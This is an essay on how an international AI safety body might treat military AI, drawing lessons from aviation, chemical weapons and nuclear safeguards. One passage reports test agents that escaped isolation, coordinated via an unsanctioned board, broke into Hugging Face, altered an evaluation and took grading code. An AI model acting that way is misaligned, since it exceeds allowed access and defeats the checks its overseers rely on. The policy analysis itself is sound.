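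On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a civilian airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union said the aircraft had been on a spying mission. In May 1984 a special session of ICAO's assembly added Article 3 bis to the convention. The article bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and from endangering the people on board if they intercept one. States may still order an intruding aircraft to land, and the article does not affect their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence.

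So a treaty that did not apply to military aircraft now restricted what military pilots could do. The change took effect only in 1998, 14 years after its adoption, once enough states had ratified it. It did not end such disasters. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298. In May 2025 ICAO's council, its governing body, found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations in the flight 17 case, a decision Russia rejected. Even so, a civilian agency had ruled on the conduct of armed forces without any power to inspect them.

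The arrangement works well in peacetime because air forces and airlines use the same sky. Fighter pilots do not want to hit airliners, and radar and wreckage make failures hard to hide. It works badly when an army expects an attack and has only seconds to identify an aircraft. Outside investigators also depend on the state involved for evidence. Soviet ships secretly recovered the flight recorders of Korean Air Lines flight 007, and ICAO could complete its investigation only after Russia handed them over in the early 1990s.

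A treaty could impose a similar duty on the defence ministry in the earlier example, which shares a general-purpose model with a hospital. The ministry could keep using its copy for planning or targeting without inspections, but it would have to test whether the model could spread from its network to civilian ones, keep the means to shut it down, and warn other countries if the model escaped. Armies would have some reason to comply, since a runaway model could damage their own systems too. The United States and China have accepted the aviation duty for decades without having to reveal secrets. Trager and colleagues, who based their certification scheme partly on ICAO, similarly excluded the military.

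The comparison is weaker when it comes to learning from failures. A plane crash is public and kills a limited number of people, so states could wait for a disaster and then amend the treaty. If an army's model escaped or helped somebody build a pathogen, outsiders might not trace the damage back to it, and the first accident could be far worse than the loss of an airliner. The duty would therefore need more detail at the start than the Chicago Convention has, including a list of the tests that due regard requires.

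### Chemical weapons and a ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no military exemption. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The OPCW checks compliance in depots, laboratories and factories. Eight of the 193 members have declared stockpiles.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, law enforcement or protection against chemical attack, and its type and amount fit that purpose. For example, a waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that drops a barrel of it on a town has used a chemical weapon. Negotiators therefore did not have to list every dangerous substance, though they did list the most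 worrying ones to guide inspectors.

Armies are allowed to do some chemical work, such as making small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals. An army with 100 tonnes of sarin would break this limit even if it said the sarin was for testing masks. Inspectors cannot measure intentions, so the limit gives them a quantity to check.

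The destruction of declared stockpiles is the Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success. Inspectors watched as members destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared munitions in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The two countries, which had owned most of the world's declared stock, opened military depots to foreign inspectors for years. Neither has offered similar access for military AI.

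Governments had good reasons to ban chemical weapons. Modern armies can protect their troops against gas, which is hard to control once released and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, long before the treaty existed. Inspectors were checking that governments did something they had already decided to do. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy shows that AI is very different. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a ban on all military AI modeled on the chemical weapons treaty.

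The convention has worked much less well against states that cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2018 the OPCW confirmed that a nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Russia had by then finished destroying all the chemical weapons it had declared.

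For such cases the convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member state, military or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets, but must still try to satisfy the inspectors. It can also keep them outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

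No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in more than 29 years, although the United States has repeatedly accused others of breaking the treaty. A government that asked for one would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused state could ask for an inspection in return. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain instead invited OPCW experts to examine samples, which needed no Russian cooperation. A 1998 US law also weakened the tool by letting the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty allows no such refusal.

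Advocates of a civilian-only mandate can reasonably question the value of a right to inspect military sites that nobody uses. The right may deter some cheating, but that effect can't be measured. An AI body whose inspections depended on governments accusing one another would probably carry out just as few. A body that chose sites at random, or inspected every data centre above a certain size, would spare members the political consequences of making an accusation. The OPCW already carries out routine inspections of chemical factories this way, and states accept them.

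A ban by purpose would suit some AI risks well. It could prohibit companies, criminals and state laboratories alike from training or adapting a model to help make biological weapons. Calling the work military would not exempt it, since military use is what the ban would most need to prevent, but some would still claim the work was defensive. The chemical weapons rules help less in judging such claims because they rely on quantity, and one copy of a model is enough to design a vaccine or a pathogen. Skill at finding software flaws is likewise useful to both defenders and attackers. Inspectors would have to judge by type alone, for example by asking why a vaccine laboratory had trained its model to make a virus spread more easily.

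### Why a copied model leaves no gap

Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that removing 9 kg of plutonium from a store leaves 9 kg less there. But an AI model is a file, so an engineer can copy it from a company's data centre to a defence ministry and leave the original in place. Inspectors who count the company's models will find none missing.

Inspectors could still use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, to check whether the hospital runs the model they tested. This corresponds to the IAEA's check that a declaration is correct. They could not use a fingerprint to check that the declaration is complete, meaning that no other copies exist. Fine-tuning a copy would also change its fingerprint, so inspectors who later found the ministry's version might not recognise where it came from.

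The loss of time is just as serious. The IAEA plans its inspections around the weeks or months a state needs to turn civilian material into bomb parts. A civilian model is already finished when the ministry copies it, and adapting it may take a few days. Inspectors who visited monthly could arrive long after the model was in use.

The agency's other tools, seals and cameras, are easier to transfer to AI because they monitor exits instead of counting what is inside. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up one byte. The resulting one-terabyte file would take about 22 hours to leave a data centre at 100 megabits per second. If inspectors installed a device that limited the outgoing connection to one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, similar to the time needed to turn used reactor fuel into a bomb. But a data centre that serves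 millions of customers needs to send out much more data than that, and someone with access to the building could carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive. A connection limit could slow a thief, but it would do little against a government that controls the building.

### Counting chips instead

Chips are more like plutonium, because a company that gives a thousand of them to an army has a thousand fewer. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so an accounting system could start at the factory and track each chip by its serial number. Large data centres are also hard to hide completely because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat.

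| | Plutonium | AI model | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing it leaves less behind | Yes | No | Yes |
| Physical traces | Radiation and particles | None | Power use and heat at large sites |
| Amount that matters | Fixed at 8 kg | One copy | Falls as chips and training methods improve |
| Change from civilian to military use | Needs processing | A copy, perhaps fine-tuned | A new program on the same chip |

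An inspectorate could also work out a rough significant quantity for chips. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, a run of that size needs 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time, or about 289,000 days on a single chip. About 3,200 chips could finish it in 90 days. Inspectors would not need to worry about a few missing chips, but they would want to notice several thousand within a month or two. The figure would need frequent revision, because chips twice as fast would reduce it to 1,600 and better training methods would lower it further.

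Counting chips would also require a starting inventory, and companies have already sold millions of them without any international register. The IAEA faced a similar problem when South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 with a store of highly enriched uranium from a secret weapons programme. Inspectors used old production records to work out how much there should have been. Chip makers have sales records, but inspectors could learn little from them about chips that later changed owners or were smuggled into a country.

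The larger difficulty is that counting chips shows where they are but not what they are used for. Highly enriched uranium has to leave the reactor to be used in a bomb, but a chip can run a hospital's diagnoses in the morning and a defence ministry's training job at night without leaving its rack. A ministry that rents computing power from a commercial data centre would not appear in the count. To learn how the chips are used, inspectors would need records of the programs they run, which are what armed forces most want to hide.

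This matters less under an upper limit on training, because inspectors would need to know that a large run took place and how big it was, but not what the ministry wanted the model for. If members insisted on a military exemption, the submarine clause suggests a compromise in which each state reports the total number and type of chips in exempt military service, but not their location or purpose. A ministry that declared 2,000 of the chips in the example would need about 145 days to reach the EU threshold, so other governments would have some idea of what it could do in secret.

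The inspectors would still have to verify that the other chips were where the state said they were and that the ministry was not using them. Australia will have to report the total amount of its exempt submarine fuel to the IAEA. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to report this total for their own submarines, and they include the United States and China, the two states whose chip totals would matter most.

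## Three designs for an AI safety body and the arguments over each

A civilian-only body would require nothing of armed forces, not even a report of how many AI chips they hold. A threshold treaty would put companies and defence ministries under the same limits whenever they trained a large enough model. A compromise would set up a civilian body and add a short military annex to its founding treaty.

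### Certifying countries and leaving armies out

The best-developed civilian-only design is the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed in August 2023. Its members would agree on minimum safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models, and the organisation would certify countries whose own regulators enforce those standards. National rules might require a licence for any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and another for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Companies would normally deal with their national regulators, so an American developer would show its code only to American officials. This would protect the developer's secrets, but a country's certificate would be only as reliable as its regulator.

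Trade bans enforce the certificates. Suppose country A has a certificate and country B has none, because B's regulator lets developers skip the safety tests. Country A must then ban imports of goods that depend on B's AI, such as a car designed with one of B's models. In the strictest version, a country must enforce the ban to stay certified, so if A kept buying the cars it could lose its certificate and its export markets. Governments usually have to cooperate to punish a country that breaks the rules, but here they would have to cooperate to avoid punishing it.

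The best argument for this design is that the United States and China already do something similar for air travel. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from flying to America if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, and China and the European Union have adopted related policies. This works without inspections of any air force. A body that stays out of defence sites also gives governments the least reason to fear for their military secrets. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack say they left out military and intelligence systems because they expect those to need "a distinct regulatory approach".

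Turobov, Coyle and Harding would narrow the subject further. Their paper *Moving beyond competition* studies 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It recommends that states cooperate on health, education, farming, the environment and cybersecurity, the five fields where they think security worries are smallest. The first four are easy to defend, but cybersecurity is harder because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for an army.

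The weak point of a civilian-only body is that governments could relabel civilian work as military. If a government put a company's largest training run under a defence contract, the run would no longer need a licence from the regulator. Strict civilian rules would make this more tempting, especially in a race. Trager and colleagues concede that states behind the technological frontier may have the strongest incentives to cut corners on safety. They also recall that the first nuclear test went ahead even though Manhattan Project scientists saw a small risk that it would ignite the atmosphere.

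Companies have little to gain from relabelling civilian models as military, because they need civilian customers. A model trained under a defence contract would have to meet the civilian rules before anyone could sell it to the public. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts, worth up to $200 million for each company, are small compared with what the leading developers earn from other customers. A company could still train a very large model as a military project and then use its answers to train a smaller one for sale, which is called distillation. The regulator would see only the smaller training run. The body's founders could close this gap by making developers declare every model that contributed to the one on sale, including exempt ones. Since the regulator is national, its staff could hold the necessary security clearances.

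This answer does not address a government that trains a model for its own use and never sells it. Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that private companies dominated the field "at least for now". If that changed, the exemption would cover the most capable models, and other countries would not learn of the change through the certification scheme.

### What an exempt cluster could train

How quickly a government could train such a model depends mainly on how many chips it has. Suppose again that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, and that all the chips work on one training run without interruption. A military cluster of 200,000 chips would then perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A cluster of 20,000 chips would need about five months.

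| Size of training run | 1,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | 14 days | 35 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 145 days | 14 days |

The real times could well be shorter, because newer chips are faster and programmers can make a chip calculate with fewer digits, which speeds it up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives examples in which an H100 runs about two and a half times as fast as the table assumes. At that speed, the 200,000 chips would finish in six days.

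Such a cluster would be hard to hide. The MIRI researchers think a data centre with 100,000 of these chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect data centres with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A military exemption would therefore hide the cluster's use more than its existence. Rival governments would know that the site could train a leading model in two weeks, but not whether it was doing so or sorting satellite photographs. The site could also train a model in two weeks and sort photographs for the rest of the year, so a yearly visit would probably miss the training.

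A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also miss many civilian models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train these models had typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge the training of models that anyone can buy and test, they are unlikely to be more accurate about military models, which they never see.

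Any fixed threshold also weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. The MIRI researchers use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year, while Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that it falls about sixfold. At the slower rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips that now takes 145 days to train a model could train an equally capable one in 16 days two years from now. Drafters would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same abilities, and each reduction would bring in more data centres, including military ones.

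### The same limits for companies and armies

The MIRI draft sets its limits far below 10²⁶ operations. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval. States would also have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each government would promise not to conduct forbidden training or permit it on its territory, so defence ministries would have no exemption.

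Similar proposals came before it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would impose special duties above a computing threshold. A network of AI safety institutes would audit developers and could pause their work.

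The argument for covering everybody is that a dangerous model can do harm before anyone decides what to use it for. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

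No hospital or army was using these agents. Under a mandate based on who uses the AI, there would have been no user to classify, and a mandate that begins when a company sells a product would have begun too late. A defence ministry that develops cyber agents has to run much the same tests, probably on agents with fewer restrictions, and might never tell anyone if one escaped.

The incident is weaker evidence on two other points. A civilian-only body that defined its scope by who builds a model would have covered the test, because OpenAI is a company. A computing threshold would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents escaped during testing and a limit on training helps only if it stops developers from creating such agents. The incident does show that inspectors need access to development and testing, and that a military exemption would remove that access where the tests are likely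 to be most aggressive.

Armies would object most to the inspectors. For any run that needs approval, the MIRI draft requires the developer to give supervised access to all training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the run in writing. The rule also applies to fine-tuning, and a cluster of 200,000 chips passes 10²² operations in about two minutes. A Chinese official could therefore stop the Pentagon from adapting a model to its classified records, and an American official could do the same to the People's Liberation Army.

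*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that the problem goes beyond obstinacy because the access that reassures a rival also gives it useful information. An inspector in a military data centre might learn how many chips the army has and when the centre is busiest, and a sudden rise in activity could reveal preparations for an operation. Daley recalls the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors on the ground. An AI treaty that exempted defence sites would likewise avoid inspections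 by leaving out the activities that require them.

Supporters of a threshold treaty have several ways to reduce the exposure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would spare most military computers. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. According to its commentary, militaries and intelligence agencies might want no monitoring at all, for example, but somebody would still have to verify that they were not training forbidden models. Other states might also find the special treatment unfair, according to the commentary.

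A data centre could be monitored from outside, much as some missile factories once were. Under the 1987 agreement on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories without going in. They could weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. Inspectors at a data centre would instead measure electricity, heat and network traffic. The MIRI researchers think this would give some clues but not enough assurance by itself.

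Checking the cables is more promising. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. A military data centre with only slow cables between its chips could run models for its analysts but would struggle to train a large one, and an inspector could check the cables without seeing any programs. The military would have to give up most fine-tuning at that site. The check also becomes less reliable as developers learn to spread training over many small clusters, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that they are increasingly succeeding.

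Daley describes chips that might eventually be able to prove how they had been used without revealing the training process. The MIRI researchers cite a 2024 estimate that developing versions that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspections can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet. This helps with commercial data centres but does little for defence sites, where owners want to avoid physical inspections above all.

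For undeclared sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, and at the start its only members are the United States and China, so either government could veto an inspection of its own site. Under the chemical weapons convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. The veto probably makes the draft easier for both powers to accept, but it also means that each would still rely mainly on its own spies and satellites to watch the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre that was underwater or carefully hidden.

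Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic and argue that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Even if they are right, a government still needs a reason to accept the constraint. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, by Trager and his co-authors, finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Chemical weapons fit this finding because the major powers could do without them. The paper also argues that some of the difficulties in verifying limits on AI may have no technical solution. It turns instead to an international monopoly on advanced AI, an idea from the early nuclear age that would need less intrusive monitoring but would require states to give up some sovereignty.

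NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, objects that arms control is the wrong tool. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability and the rivalry over it as a competition for chips, factories, talent and energy, so it sees no sense in counting and capping weapons. This is a good argument against treating models like missiles, but it is less effective against the MIRI draft, which counts chips and operations, some of the inputs that NIPP considers decisive. The objection still has some force, because a government that capped these inputs would limit its economy as well as its army, and so would give up more by signing the treaty.

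The MIRI researchers accept that their treaty would end the United States' lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaks of sensitive information. They answer that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. They concede that in 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would act. Their answer is strong for superintelligence but weaker for the models that the limit of 10²⁴ operations would actually forbid. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that many operations to train. The limit is low on purpose, because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Armies could keep running the models they already have, but they would have to give up better ones, many of which might be useful and fairly safe. A general who does not share the researchers'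 fear of extinction would see no benefit in giving them up.

### A civilian body with a military annex

A military annex would leave armed forces outside the body's ordinary rules but give them a few specific duties. It could require them to give notice of large training runs and protect civilians from accidents, and it could ban a short list of uses. Governments could adopt any of these parts separately. The design has no founding text as complete as the MIRI draft.

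Daley works through a model notice agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size. A joint secretariat would receive tamper-evident records of how chips had been used, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for limited access to a site if it found evidence of a breach. Neither country would have to limit its training. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but a useful one because it makes surprises less damaging. Under an annex, armed forces could disclose even less, perhaps only the date of a run, the number of chips and the expected number of operations.

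In the computing example, a cluster of 200,000 chips could finish six runs of 10²⁶ operations between quarterly reports, so an army would have to give notice before each run. Thirty days' notice, about twice the length of a run, would give other governments some time to ask questions. A lower threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models, but the same cluster passes it in 35 hours, so a busy ministry might have to file notices every week, which would reveal how often it trains models. Reporting only a total number of chips, as in the compromise modelled on the submarine clause, would reveal less, but other governments would not learn what the army had trained.

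This design deals with relabelling better than a plain exemption. A company could still move a training run under a defence contract, but the run would appear in the military notices, and a sudden rise in military training while civilian training fell would be easy to spot. An annex could also require states to provide at least a list of their defence rules on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that governments often leave these rules unpublished.

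Critics can reply that a government that wants to cheat will not give notice. Nobody would have the right to enter a defence site to check, and a complete-looking set of notices might make other countries less watchful. This objection is serious for small clusters but less so for large ones, because rivals can see the buildings and estimate what the clusters could do. If satellites found a site the size of the 200,000-chip cluster and the owner had declared only 20,000 chips, the body could ask about the difference without seeing any secrets. A false notice would also breach a treaty, whereas a government that says nothing today breaks no promise.

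A government that expects to stay ahead has a better reason to refuse. Daley accepts that if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader loses by giving warning and has no incentive to join. Warning becomes attractive only when neither side can be sure that a lead will last, so the size of the American lead matters. The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best models on public sale. Such a small gap should make warning more attractive to Washington, but American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and officials who know about them may feel more secure.

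Notices might also speed up a race. If Beijing announced a very large military run, American planners could cite it to demand an even larger one. But governments already react to rumours about each other's data centres, and they can usually imagine worse from a rumour than from a figure. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

The duty to protect civilians would be the due-regard duty from aviation, and the July 2026 break-in suggests some of the detail it needs. Besides being able to shut down its cyber agents, a ministry testing them would have to isolate the test from the internet, monitor whether the agents communicate with one another, and warn the owner of any outside system they entered. Much of the evidence of a failure would be on the victim's computers, which the civilian body could examine without visiting the ministry, much as investigators can study an airliner's wreckage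 without inspecting an air base.

Even with that evidence, outsiders might mistake the accident for ordinary spying, because intelligence services break into foreign networks on purpose. A ministry whose AI agents had escaped could also deny everything. The duty to warn would work best between governments that both feared such accidents. Washington and Beijing could send the warnings through the incident channel they agreed to in September 2026, if they decided that it covered military systems.

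A list of banned uses would need to be short. CNAS (2022) reviewed research on why some weapons bans succeed, including eight factors identified by legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. A ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and states clearly what it allows. Countries tend to resist banning a weapon that has already proved useful or is their only means of achieving some goal. A ban on all military AI would meet none of these criteria for success. AI for choosing targets, planning operations or attacking networks is also too useful to be included, whatever the legal or moral case against it.

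A few uses would qualify for a list of banned AI uses. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a ban on letting AI make that decision would formalize a promise both countries have already made. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons, and the list could also forbid anyone to train or adapt an AI model to help develop them. States could also ban the release of AI that copies itself between computers and that nobody can shut down.

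A list of bans would prohibit things few governments want to do, which is also the problem with China's five-part test for autonomous weapons. The list would still be useful in one respect. Because the bans would also bind armed forces, a defence ministry could not lawfully ask a developer to remove a model's refusal to help with biological weapons.

A government that wants a threshold treaty might accept an annex as a first step. The MIRI researchers describe a staged path to their proposed agreement that begins with openness and confidence-building. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, notes that states may prefer smaller first steps that keep the option of a shutdown open. Opponents of any military limits could see the same passages as a reason to refuse the annex.

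Stronger limits can also take a long time to follow a modest first agreement. The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which prevented a great deal of fallout, but underground testing continued. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. The United States kept testing until 1992, and a complete ban, finalized in 1996, has still not entered into force. An AI annex would need tightening sooner, because a cluster that takes five months to train a given model today might take a few weeks in two years. Its drafters could include a threshold that falls each year unless members vote to stop it, so a government that wanted to leave the annex unchanged would have to say so publicly.
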